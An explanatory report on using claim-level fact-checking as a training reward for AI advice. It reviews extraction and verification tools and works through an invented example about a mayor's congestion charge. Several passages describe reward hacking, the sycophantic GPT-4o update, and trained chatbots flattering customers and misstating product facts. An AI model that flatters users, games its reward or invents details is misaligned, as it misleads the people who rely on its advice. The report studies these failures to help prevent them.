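# Claim-level fact checking as a training reward for AI advice

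## What a fact-checking reward is and what an advisory answer contains

A claim-level fact-checking reward is a way to score a language model's long answers during training. Software splits each answer into short factual statements, searches for evidence on each one, and gives the answer a score that rises with the share of statements the evidence supports. Researchers developed the method for factual requests, such as a short biography. Advice relies on facts too, so the method could help train a system that advises an investor or a city government. But advice also contains judgements, which search results can rarely settle.

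### How a reward trains a model

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Developers first shape those probabilities by training the model on a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next steps. The company fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, it has the model write responses to a prompt, gives each response a rating, called the reward, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

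Suppose a model writes four answers to one question, and they score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, for an average of 0.7. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts that average from each score and uses the difference to set the direction and strength of the update. The wording of the best answer, at +0.2, becomes more likely, and the wording of the two weakest, at −0.1 each, becomes less likely. The algorithm doesn't record why an answer scored well, so if high-scoring answers happen to be shorter or more flattering, training will teach the model to write that way. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without improving what its designers wanted to measure.

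For mathematics and programming, a computer can score an answer by checking the result or running the code. For most other requests, developers have turned to human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. That prediction serves as the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

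All of these rewards are dense, meaning that a signal is available for every answer, or even every part of it, soon after the model writes it. Other rewards are available only after an event resolves. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to forecast events using only news published before a cutoff date. The model gave an event a probability *p*, and its reward was the natural logarithm of *p* if the event happened and of 1 − *p* if it did not. A forecast of 80 per cent therefore earns −0.22 when the event occurs and −1.61 when it does not. The forecasts looked ahead by days to several weeks, but training avoided the wait by using events that had already resolved. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and let the model run its own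 searches.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) waits for real outcomes before rewarding the model. At 20:00 each day, the system gives the model a batch of questions and stores its searches and forecasts. At 20:30 the next evening, it looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and then updates the model. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a two-degree band on a given day. This question suits such training because it has a yes-or-no answer within a day and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. Advice usually has no yes-or-no answer that soon, and it usually affects the outcome.

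### Why advice is hard to reward

The obvious dense reward for advice is the approval of the person who asked for it. OpenAI saw one way this can go wrong in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The changes included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

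Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when correcting them would serve them better. The OpenAI case involved several changes at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of approval. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer by training small chatbots to advise simulated customers on products, restaurants and university courses. Only the chatbot could see every feature of the options. When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. In the shopping task, that value ended below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. One trained model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the sets on offer had that resolution, when none did. The decline reversed when customers learned how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating. The models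 were already old by 2025 and the customers were also language models, so the experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of its size in current products.

Studies with real people give similar results, with qualifications. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did, and that participants rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. The study was about personal conflicts, which may stir feelings that policy questions do not. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same assistant. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The version instructed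 to put accuracy first finished with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, against 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. But participants rated the accurate version lower, by 0.78 points out of five on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. They may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. Participants rated the two deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

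The bias in actual training data also looks smaller than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one in three collections of human preferences. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right. In one collection, though, the gap reached 23.4 points on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Approval therefore has some value as a signal for advice, but it is unreliable, especially where the user most needs to be contradicted.

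The outcomes of advice would be a better training signal if they came in time. For example, a council may need years to approve and install a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a busy part of a city, and longer to learn its effects. Even then, it can't observe the same city without the charge, and fuel prices or a recession may also have changed the traffic. Each episode of advice yields one late and ambiguous signal, but a training run needs thousands.

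### The proposal, and two kinds of claim

Long factual answers pose a similar difficulty, and in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual rewards fail there. No fixed rule can check a page of prose the way a computer can check a sum. A language model acting as judge makes factual errors, and human fact checkers cost about four dollars an answer, according to a 2023 estimate the team cites. The team instead sped up VeriScore, an existing tool that breaks an answer into claims and checks each one by web search. This cut the average check from two minutes to under five seconds, fast enough to run during training. One pass through about 4,000 training prompts, with four answers to each, requires scoring some 16,000 answers.

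In the proposed method for advice, software extracts atomic claims from the model's answer, each a short statement carrying one piece of information. A verifier, which is a model or procedure that compares claims with evidence, labels each claim supported if the evidence backs it, contradicted if the evidence opposes it, or unresolved if the evidence does not settle it. The reward is factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims, with some corrections. The corrections matter because precision alone does not measure relevance. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproduction study, found that true claims that were irrelevant to the question received the same reward as true claims that addressed it.

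Chen and colleagues trained on questions that ask for facts. How much the method can reward in advice depends on how much of the advice consists of checkable claims, which a search result or reference document could support or contradict. The rest are interpretive claims about cause, comparison, significance, what is likely to happen or what is best to do, which no single source settles. Some interpretive claims are much better founded than others, but establishing that takes an argument from several pieces of evidence.

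Investment research contains this mixture. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) extracted 77,272 claims from 1,440 AI-written memos and compared them with the companies' official disclosures. The claims ranged from quarterly figures to causal attributions and analytical judgements. The team's verifier labelled 8 to 19 per cent of them "not applicable", meaning they fell outside direct factual verification, with the share depending on which system wrote the memo. Policy advice probably contains a larger share of such claims, because the instructions for these memos forbade investment ratings and price targets, which a client would want advice on.

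Causal claims in those memos also show how an interpretation can pass as a fact. The verifier checks a causal statement by searching the text of the disclosures. If a company blames a poor quarter on bad weather and the memo repeats this, the claim can pass, although the match shows only that the company gave that explanation. Luo and colleagues state that their labels record agreement with the chosen documents, not absolute truth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues met the same limit when they graded users' claims, and made separate categories for contested claims, claims that rest on values or faith, and personal experiences that no outsider can confirm.

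### An example: the mayor's congestion charge

The following case is invented, down to its figures and the name of the neighbouring city. A mayor asks an AI advisor whether the city should bring in a congestion charge. The advisor's full answer holds 12 claims:

> (1) About 62,000 cars enter your city centre on a normal working day. (2) The average speed of traffic there has fallen by 18 per cent since 2019. (3) The nearby city of Eastmere charges drivers to enter its centre. (4) Traffic in the centre of Eastmere has dropped by 15 per cent since the charge began. (5) National law allows your council to bring in a charge. (6) Morning buses into your centre have room for another 6,000 passengers. (7) Your transport department estimates that installation will cost 20 million euros. (8) In this spring's poll, 58 per cent of residents opposed a charge. (9) The charge caused the drop in Eastmere's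 traffic. (10) Eastmere is a fair comparison for your city. (11) Opposition will fade once residents have lived with the charge for some months. (12) You should bring in the charge before the next election.

Claims 1 to 8 are checkable. Claims 9 to 12 are interpretive.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Car numbers | The city's traffic counts | Supported |
| 2. Fall in traffic speed | The city's speed records | Supported |
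| 3. Eastmere's charge | Eastmere council's website | Supported |
| 4. Drop in Eastmere's traffic | Eastmere's published traffic counts | Supported |
| 5. Legal power to charge | The text of the national transport law | Supported |
| 6. Spare bus capacity | The bus operator's passenger counts, which show room for about 1,500 | Contradicted |
| 7. Installation cost | The transport department's study | Supported |
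| 8. Poll | The polling company's report | Supported |
| 9. The charge caused the drop | Eastmere's traffic trend before the charge, roadworks, fuel prices, traffic in similar cities without a charge | No single source settles it |
| 10. Eastmere is a fair comparison | Both cities' size, bus networks and commuting patterns | No single source settles it |
| 11. Opposition will fade | Polls from other cities before and after a charge, local politics | No single source settles it |
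| 12. Act before the election | All of the above, and what the mayor wants to achieve | No single source settles it |

A fact check handles errors like the one in claim 6 well, and this one matters a good deal to the decision. Drivers who give up their cars need another way into town, and if the buses can carry only a quarter of the number in the answer, the case for acting soon is weaker. The mayor could not have spotted the mistake by reading the answer, since claim 6 sounds as confident as the claims around it.

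Claims 4 and 9 are harder to keep apart because the same sentence can seem to support both. A newspaper report that "the charge cut Eastmere's traffic by 15 per cent" is decent evidence for the size of the drop, but its only support for the cause is the reporter's word. A verifier that accepted the sentence for claim 9 would reward the advisor for repeating a common belief, whether or not anyone had tested it.

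Seven of the eight checkable claims have support. If the software extracts only those eight, factual precision is 87.5 per cent. If it extracts all 12 claims and finds no support for the four interpretive ones, precision falls to 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent. The reward therefore depends on which claims the software extracts as well as on the evidence the verifier finds.

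## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The claims in the advisor's answer to the mayor were easy to count because each sentence made only one. Most answers are denser. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide that mixture, so the software first splits the sentence into separate claims.

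Suppose the advisor had written, "Eastmere brought in its charge two years ago and traffic there has dropped by 15 per cent, which is an impressive result." Extracting the claims from this sentence takes five steps.

1. Cut the answer into sentences.
2. Split each sentence into atomic claims. This one holds a claim about the date, a claim about the traffic and a remark about the result.
3. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "Traffic there has dropped by 15 per cent" becomes "Traffic in the centre of Eastmere has dropped by 15 per cent since the city brought in its charge", because a search engine cannot tell where "there" is.
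4. Drop what no source could check, which here means the word "impressive".
5. Remove repeats. If the closing paragraph gives the 15 per cent figure again, the claim should still count once.

Existing tools merge, reorder or skip some of these steps. These differences affect how many claims reach the verifier and sometimes what the claims mean.

### Where the method began

Min and colleagues built FActScore to measure how accurately language models write short biographies. They called atomic claims "atomic facts". A language model first split each biography into facts, human annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. An answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. In the paper's opening example, one biography scores 66.7 per cent and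 another 10 per cent, while an all-or-nothing rule would have given both zero.

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Min and colleagues state that the method does not apply where facts are "more nuanced, open-ended, and debatable", as a good part of any advisory answer is. The facts in advice also differ in importance. The mayor's decision may depend on the number of free seats on the morning buses, but the formula gives that claim the same weight as the claim that Eastmere has a charge.

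FActScore also shows why relevance is awkward to handle. Its annotators marked roughly 10 to 16 per cent of facts as irrelevant to the request, depending on the model. The published percentages only add up if those facts stayed in the total, so padding lowered a model's score. The automated version labels facts only as supported or not supported, so a true but irrelevant fact raises the score. The reproduction study described earlier found the same weakness in rewards.

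The choice of software also affects the score. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced the commercial models in FActScore with open ones, one to split the text and another to check it. GPT-4 scored 50, compared with 73 and 60 in the original's two automated versions. The new version still ranked ten language models in the same order as the original version that used ChatGPT as its checker. Because both components changed, the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from the splitting. It suggests that a score of 70 means little unless the reader knows which tool produced it, and that comparisons made with one tool are safer.

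### Leaving out what cannot be checked

FActScore turns everything in the text into claims. SAFE, a 2024 tool that reused FActScore's splitting instructions and added a rewriting step, does the same. When an answer contains opinions, both tools send the verifier claims such as "I am 1000% better", and the answer loses points when the verifier finds no evidence. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) instead extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes a single event or state and includes the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. The tool ignores fiction, subjective opinion and, importantly for this report, advice.

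VeriScore works through the answer one sentence at a time. For each sentence, the model also gets up to three sentences before it, one sentence after it and the user's question, and it splits, filters and rewrites in a single step. Three human raters compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93 per cent of 360 judgements. The test favoured VeriScore somewhat, since the raters had to pick the list with the least uncheckable content and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's own relevance check to save time and money. They also objected that the check sometimes threw away claims that a search could have verified.

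The number of verifiable claims in an answer varies a lot with the request. Song and colleagues counted them in GPT-4's answers and scored 16 models on six kinds of request. The GPT-4o scores below combine factual precision with the number of supported claims. The models are now outdated, but the differences between the rows are still informative.

| Kind of request | Verifiable claims per sentence | GPT-4o's score |
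|---|---|---|
| Continue a passage of non-fiction | 2.31 | 70.9 |
| Explain an object or concept | 2.24 | 86.7 |
| Write a biography | 2.08 | 56.7 |
| Answer a history question | 1.90 | 61.4 |
| Explain something in plain language | 1.71 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary requests that users sent to ChatGPT | 0.92 | 51.5 |

Creative stories, which the team left out of this comparison, had 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence. The ranking of models also changed with the kind of request, so a good score on biographies is weak evidence that a model will do well on other kinds. Advice is probably closer to the bottom row than the top, because much of it is recommendations and reasons.

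*VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, adopted VeriScore's definition, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still used VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. But VeriScore's filter is stricter than its definition suggests. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, broke sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers into small elements, sorted these into verifiable and unverifiable, and checked which ones appeared in the extracted claims. VeriScore excluded 97 per cent of the unverifiable elements but captured only 56 per cent of the verifiable ones. SAFE captured 87 per cent of the verifiable elements but excluded only 26 per cent of the unverifiable ones. In training, a model would receive no penalty for errors in sentences that a strict filter skipped.

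Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft built their own extractor, Claimify, to avoid that trade-off. It first checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the parts that aren't. It then looks for ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence reports that John stressed the support he had from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", and the point about mentorship may be John's or the writer's. If the question and the surrounding text would not lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. Otherwise, it splits the sentence into claims and puts any detail it inferred in square brackets so that readers can see what it added.

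Claimify captured 88 per cent of the verifiable elements and left out 89 per cent of the unverifiable ones. About 99 per cent of its claims followed from the source text, a tie with VeriScore. These results come from one collection of answers and one model, GPT-4o. The inventors of Claimify also designed the test, though they checked samples of the automatic grading by hand.

Borderline cases matter most for an advisor, whose answers contain many lists with items that could be read as either advice or fact. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources". It could be a recommendation, which no source can verify, or a report of something a company has done, which a source can verify. The line that introduces the list shows which it is, but an extractor that sees only a few sentences of context may miss that line.

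### What a split can lose

An extractor can find every verifiable claim in an answer and still leave some of them incomplete. From an answer about gold, SAFE extracted the claim "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", but the answer had made this conditional on demand for gold jewellery disappearing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report this example in *VERIFACT*. Four annotators read 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from ordinary answers and judged 12.7 per cent of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, 38 per cent contained an ambiguous reference, and 6 per cent made a comparison without naming the other side.

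The extractor also missed an average of 1.24 claims in each of these answers, typically links in time or cause between two statements. An answer might say that one event caused another, and the extractor would list both events but omit the causal link. Both claims can then pass the check even if the link is false. Song and colleagues give an example that resembles much advisory prose, in which Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Evidence that he won and that he had this reputation doesn't show that the win solidified it.

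Missing context can also make a true claim look false. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which a guest called John Smith supports government regulation. Shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim could fail because a search turns up his opposition to regulation in some other field. They therefore propose testing whether a claim has enough context by adding everything the source offers, searching again and seeing whether the verdict changes. Claimify's claims passed about 81 per cent of the time, against 78 to 79 per cent for the other three extractors. The gain is small, and nearly a fifth of Claimify's claims may still lack context they need.

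VeriFact, built by Liu and colleagues, adds a repair stage to SAFE. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing links. If at least one of them finds a problem, a model rewrites the incomplete claim or writes a new claim for the missing link. In a test against four earlier extractors, 22.5 per cent of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 41.7 per cent for the best of the others. Missing links fell from 1.22 per answer with SAFE alone to 0.76 with VeriFact.

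These rates are much higher than the 12.7 per cent above because the team chose answers in which such errors were frequent. GPT-4o did the counting and was also one of the three models in the repair stage, which could have biased the result in VeriFact's favour. A version of VeriFact without GPT-4o still did well, at 26.3 per cent.

Repairing incomplete claims affects the reward because it changes verdicts. When annotators completed the claims by hand, 24.9 per cent of the repaired claims received a different verdict. Far fewer claims were supported, and more were contradicted. Careless splitting therefore tends to make answers look more accurate than they are, and a model in training would be rewarded for that apparent accuracy.

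### How finely to split

Fine claims show exactly where an error is, give an answer credit for the parts it got right, and work well as focused search queries. But nobody has defined how fine the claims should be. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that the splitting could continue to "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They left atomicity out of their criteria for this reason, and because earlier studies had not found that it reliably improves fact checking.

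Splitting an answer very finely also produces overlapping claims. SAFE split one sentence into the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If every claim has equal weight, that sentence counts four times. Removing duplicates would not help much, since the claims differ in wording. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed the duplicates within each sentence from 73,681 extracted claims, this removed only 452.

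In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared extractors by how well they helped a verifier separate supported from unsupported text. The score below is macro-F1, which weighs performance on the two groups equally, averaged over six test settings.

| Extractor | Claims per input, on average | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.92 | 65.5 |
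| VeriScore's instructions | 8.33 | 69.8 |
| Distill and Align Decomposition | 8.14 | 71.8 |
| DyDecomp, which decides whether to split at all | 1.66 | 65.9 |

Extractors in the middle of the range did best, but the extractors differ in more than the number of claims, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of granularity. With DyDecomp, which produces very coarse claims, the verifier recognised 94 per cent of the supported long Copilot answers but only 8 per cent of the unsupported ones. A long answer with one false statement looks largely right, and a search based on the whole passage is unlikely to find the page that contradicts that statement.

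Magomere and colleagues' own extractor handles each sentence in one call to a model. It finds the verifiable part, fills in the context, lists the relationships the sentence depends on, such as cause, time, comparison or attribution, and then writes claims that keep those relationships. A small model first learned this routine from the outputs of a much larger one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct formatting, for the accuracy of the verifier's eventual verdict, and for claim quality, which another model judged against a checklist. The trained extractor scored 2 points higher than VeriScore's instructions and 2.6 points higher than the same small model without training. But some other extractors did better on the two sets of long answers, which are the closest to advice.

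One of their side experiments suggests a risk in training the extractor along with the advisor. When the team skipped the larger model's examples and rewarded only formatting and the verifier's accuracy, the model wrote fewer, coarser claims, falling from 2.0 per sentence to 1.5 on one test set. Its results improved on the kind of text it had trained on and got worse on unfamiliar text. When the model learned from the examples first, the count returned to 2.0, and adding the checklist to the reward raised it to 2.4. Even then, the results on unfamiliar text stayed slightly below those of the untrained model.

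The tool in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks a sentence as a whole or in parts, depending on its structure. Without splitting the sentence, it maps the factual connections that each checkable sentence makes between people, places and things. If the map is compact and in one piece, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. If the chain of connections is long or the map has separate parts, the verifier judges each connection, and the tool writes a new claim and runs a search on it only where the evidence leaves a connection unsettled. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck checked 17.5 units per answer, compared with 33.6 for VeriScore, and ran about a third fewer searches.

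On 2,468 sentences that both tools covered, ElementCheck was better at telling supported, contradicted and unresolved sentences apart, with a balanced accuracy of 57 per cent against 52. When the team merged contradicted and unresolved, the two tools were level. The test also scored whole sentences, which suits a tool that checks whole sentences. A reward based on ElementCheck would lose some detail, because one false connection makes it reject the entire sentence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach only partly handles broad causal claims and evidence spread over several paragraphs.

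The remaining choice is whether to extract claims sentence by sentence or from the whole answer at once. Working sentence by sentence is thorough but slow. VeriScore's open version took about four hours on one graphics processor to extract claims from 400 answers, which is far too long for a training run unless many processors share the work. Reading the whole answer at once is faster and makes it easier to keep statements that span several sentences. VERIFY, a tool that works this way, missed only 0.51 links per answer in Liu and colleagues' comparison, fewer than VeriFact. This was partly because it wrote fewer and longer claims, and 43 per cent of them were incomplete.

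### The mayor's answer under two policies

The table shows how much these choices change the claims extracted from the congestion-charge answer. The fine policy splits every sentence as far as possible and keeps all the pieces. The selective policy keeps one complete claim for each verifiable statement, preserves conditions and causal links, and replaces "your city" with the city's name, written here as [City].

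| | Fine policy | Selective policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cars enter the city centre; about 62,000 cars enter it on a normal working day | About 62,000 cars enter the centre of [City] on a normal working day |
| 2 | Traffic in the centre has slowed; its average speed has fallen by 18 per cent since 2019 | The average speed of traffic in the centre of [City] has fallen by 18 per cent since 2019 |
| 3 | Eastmere is a city; Eastmere charges drivers to enter its centre | Eastmere charges drivers to enter its centre |
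| 4 | Traffic in the centre of Eastmere has dropped; it has dropped by 15 per cent since the charge began | Traffic in the centre of Eastmere has dropped by 15 per cent since its charge began |
| 5 | National law allows the council to bring in a charge | National law allows the council of [City] to bring in a congestion charge |
| 6 | Morning buses run into the centre; they have room for more passengers; they have room for another 6,000 | Morning buses into the centre of [City] have room for another 6,000 passengers |
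| 7 | The transport department has estimated the cost of installation; installation will cost 20 million euros | The transport department of [City] estimates that installation will cost 20 million euros |
| 8 | There was a poll this spring; 58 per cent of residents opposed a charge | In this spring's poll, 58 per cent of residents of [City] opposed a charge |
| 9 | Eastmere has a charge; Eastmere's traffic dropped | The charge caused the drop in traffic in the centre of Eastmere |
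| 10 | Eastmere is a fair comparison | Dropped |
| 11 | Some residents oppose the charge; opposition will fade | Dropped |
| 12 | There will be an election; the city should bring in the charge | Dropped |

The fine policy yields 23 claims. The evidence supports 18, contradicts the figure of 6,000 passengers and leaves four unresolved, so factual precision is 78 per cent. The selective policy yields nine claims. The evidence supports seven and again contradicts the passenger figure. A careful verifier would leave the causal claim in row 9 unresolved, so factual precision is also 78 per cent.

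The two policies would still train the advisor differently. Correcting the bus figure would raise its score by 11 points under the selective policy but by only 4 under the fine one, where easy claims such as "Eastmere is a city" dilute the error. An extractor can also return a different list of claims when it runs on the same answer again, and a 4-point improvement is harder to distinguish from that variation. Adding a filter for checkable claims to the fine policy would make matters worse, because it would remove the four unresolved claims and raise precision to 18 out of 19, or 95 per cent, while the most consequential mistake remained in the answer.

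Rows 7 and 9 show the two kinds of damage that Liu and colleagues measured. In row 7, the advisor called the 20 million euros an estimate by the transport department. The fine policy separates the number from its source, turns it into a flat prediction and counts it against the advisor. In row 9, the policy splits a causal claim into two true halves and rewards both, so the advisor gets full credit for a causal link that nobody has checked.

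The selective policy is the better starting point for a reward, even though it removes the recommendation itself from the score, a drawback discussed in a later section. But its claims are longer and harder to verify. Song and colleagues found that claims in plain-language explanations averaged 12 words, against seven in FActScore's biographies, and that long claims were more likely to end without a clear verdict. Row 9, for example, reaches the verifier as a single claim, so the verifier has to decide how much weight to give a newspaper's statement that "the charge cut Eastmere's traffic".

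## Checking each claim against search results or reference documents

To check the advisor's claim that morning buses have room for another 6,000 passengers, a verifier first writes a search query and retrieves passages. The simplest query is the claim itself, which VeriScore sends to Google. The passages are usually snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under each link. The verifier then uses a language model to compare the claim with the snippets and pick a verdict according to written definitions.

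SAFE, the 2024 tool whose claim lists appeared in the previous section, extended this kind of checking from Wikipedia to the open web. For each claim, a language model writes a Google query, reads the snippets and writes further queries before judging. SAFE is now mainly of historical interest. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested it on claims from long research reports, and it judged 55.9 per cent of them correctly, even with a newer model, GPT-4.1, doing the judging.

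### Where to search

The choice of source determines which claims the verifier can check. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a random sample of 1,000. Wikipedia had an article on only 567 of the subjects. A fixed list of 133 websites, including government sites, academic publishers and news agencies, had usable evidence on 779. An open Google search would have covered more, but the team wanted to keep out low-quality pages.

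Wikipedia or a general list of good websites probably won't help with the bus claim. The operator's passenger counts settle it, but a developer can only make sure the verifier sees them by collecting documents for each question in advance. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. For each training prompt, they used an existing answer as a Google query and stored up to ten of the pages it returned. The verifier searched only those pages during training, which saved a good deal of time.

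The team also discarded every prompt with fewer than three stored pages, because verdicts based on little evidence are unreliable. This filter is reasonable for general knowledge, but an advisor trained this way would get the least practice on questions about small cities and new policies. The choice of source also affects how well a trained model appears to perform, as a later section explains.

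### Missing support or contradiction

The definitions of the verdicts matter as much as the source of evidence. *VeriFastScore* uses two verdicts, and a claim is unsupported if the evidence contradicts or lacks any detail of it. Wang and colleagues use three in one of their prompts, and a claim is unresolved when sources disagree about it. *OpenFC* (2026), on fact checking by open web search, adds a fourth verdict for conflicts between credible sources. Chen, Asai and colleagues check only whether the documents contradict anything in the answer, and the whole answer gets 0 if they do and 1 if they don't.

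The table applies these rules to the bus claim. The buses did have 6,000 free places at the time of the old newspaper report, but the operator has since cut its timetable.

| What the search finds | Two verdicts | Three verdicts | Four verdicts | Contradictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's counts, with room for about 1,500 | Unsupported | Contradicted | Contradicted | Answer earns 0 |
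| Nothing about free places | Unsupported | Unresolved | Unresolved | No penalty |
| The counts and the old newspaper report | Unsupported | Unresolved | Conflicting, or contradicted if the verifier trusts the counts more | Answer probably earns 0 |
| Only the old newspaper report | Supported | Supported | Supported | No penalty |

In the third row, one outdated article turns a contradiction into an unresolved claim. In the last row, every rule accepts a false figure, and only better evidence would help.

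The rule also determines what the model learns when a search fails. Of the nine claims that the selective policy extracted from the mayor's answer, seven had support, the causal claim was unresolved, and the bus figure was wrong. Factual precision counts missing support as a failure, while an alternative leaves unresolved claims out of the total, so only contradicted claims lower the score.

| The advisor's bus figure | Does the search find the counts? | Missing support counts as failure | Only contradiction counts |
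|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (wrong) | Yes | 78% | 88% |
| 6,000 (wrong) | No | 78% | 100% |
| 1,500 (right) | Yes | 89% | 100% |
| 1,500 (right) | No | 78% | 100% |

When the search doesn't find the relevant counts, neither method can tell the right figure from a wrong one. If the reward treats missing support as failure, the advisor loses credit for true but poorly documented facts, and training will push it towards facts that are easy to look up, most of which a mayor could find without help. If the reward penalizes only contradicted claims, the advisor can invent precise details about obscure matters without penalty, and training gives it no reason to stop.

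Whether unresolved claims count can change the score greatly. In the LLMpedia sample, 68.4 per cent of claims had support in Wikipedia, 30.5 per cent were unresolved and only 1.2 per cent were contradicted. The score is 68.4 per cent if the unresolved claims count and 97.1 per cent if they don't.

Counting only contradictions also relies heavily on "contradicted" verdicts, which seem to have been the least accurate type from Saeed and Razniewski's verifier. A human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each type, and agreed with roughly nine in ten of the "supported" and "insufficient" ones. But the annotator found only 24 contradicted claims in the whole sample, so they must have disagreed with at least nine of the verifier's 33 "contradicted" verdicts.

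For advice, it makes sense to treat claims differently according to what evidence should exist. The council's legal powers, the installation cost and the passenger counts are published, so an advisor that states them should be able to cite a source, and missing support should count against it. Missing support is only weak evidence against a claim about why Eastmere's traffic fell, because that claim could be true even if no source settles it.

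### One claim at a time or the whole answer

Checking every claim separately is slow. According to *VeriFastScore*, VeriScore processes a typical answer of 14 sentences by making 14 model calls to extract claims, running 23 searches and making 23 more model calls to judge the results. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and passes all the snippets, together with the answer, to one small model, which lists the claims and their verdicts in a single pass.

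The average time fell from 104 seconds to 23. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speedup, but these averages give about 4.5-fold. The search cost per answer fell from 1.7 cents to about 1 cent.

VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's outputs, so the paper mostly measures how well it reproduces them. The two tools' scores had a correlation of 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of 12 language models. The tools should therefore rank models similarly, but a reward scores individual answers, where they agree less. Their agreement also doesn't prove that VeriFastScore is accurate, because VeriScore makes errors too, which a later section examines through a human audit.

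The first author checked 401 of VeriFastScore's verdicts by hand and judged 8.5 per cent wrong. In 76 per cent of those errors, the tool had accepted a claim that the evidence did not support. Often the evidence concerned a similar thing in another place or period, so a figure for last year's buses could pass as this year's. The team also tried a model that scores the answer directly, without listing claims. Its accuracy was 75 per cent on the training data but 45 per cent on new data, and they abandoned it.

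Chen, Asai and colleagues' verifier also reads the whole answer in one pass, but its task is easier because it only looks for a contradiction. This let them score two to four times as many answers in the same time as with a VeriScore reward. However, a score of 0 for the mayor's answer would not show which claim caused it.

Splitting an answer into claims may also change how accurate the verdict is. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this without searching. Given a question and a reference answer, a language model labeled a candidate answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. In one version, the model split the candidate into claims and checked each against the reference. In another, it judged the candidate as a whole against a short list of criteria. In a third, it split the reference and checked whether the candidate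 covered each part. Each of the three test sets had 200 questions, with two candidate answers per question.

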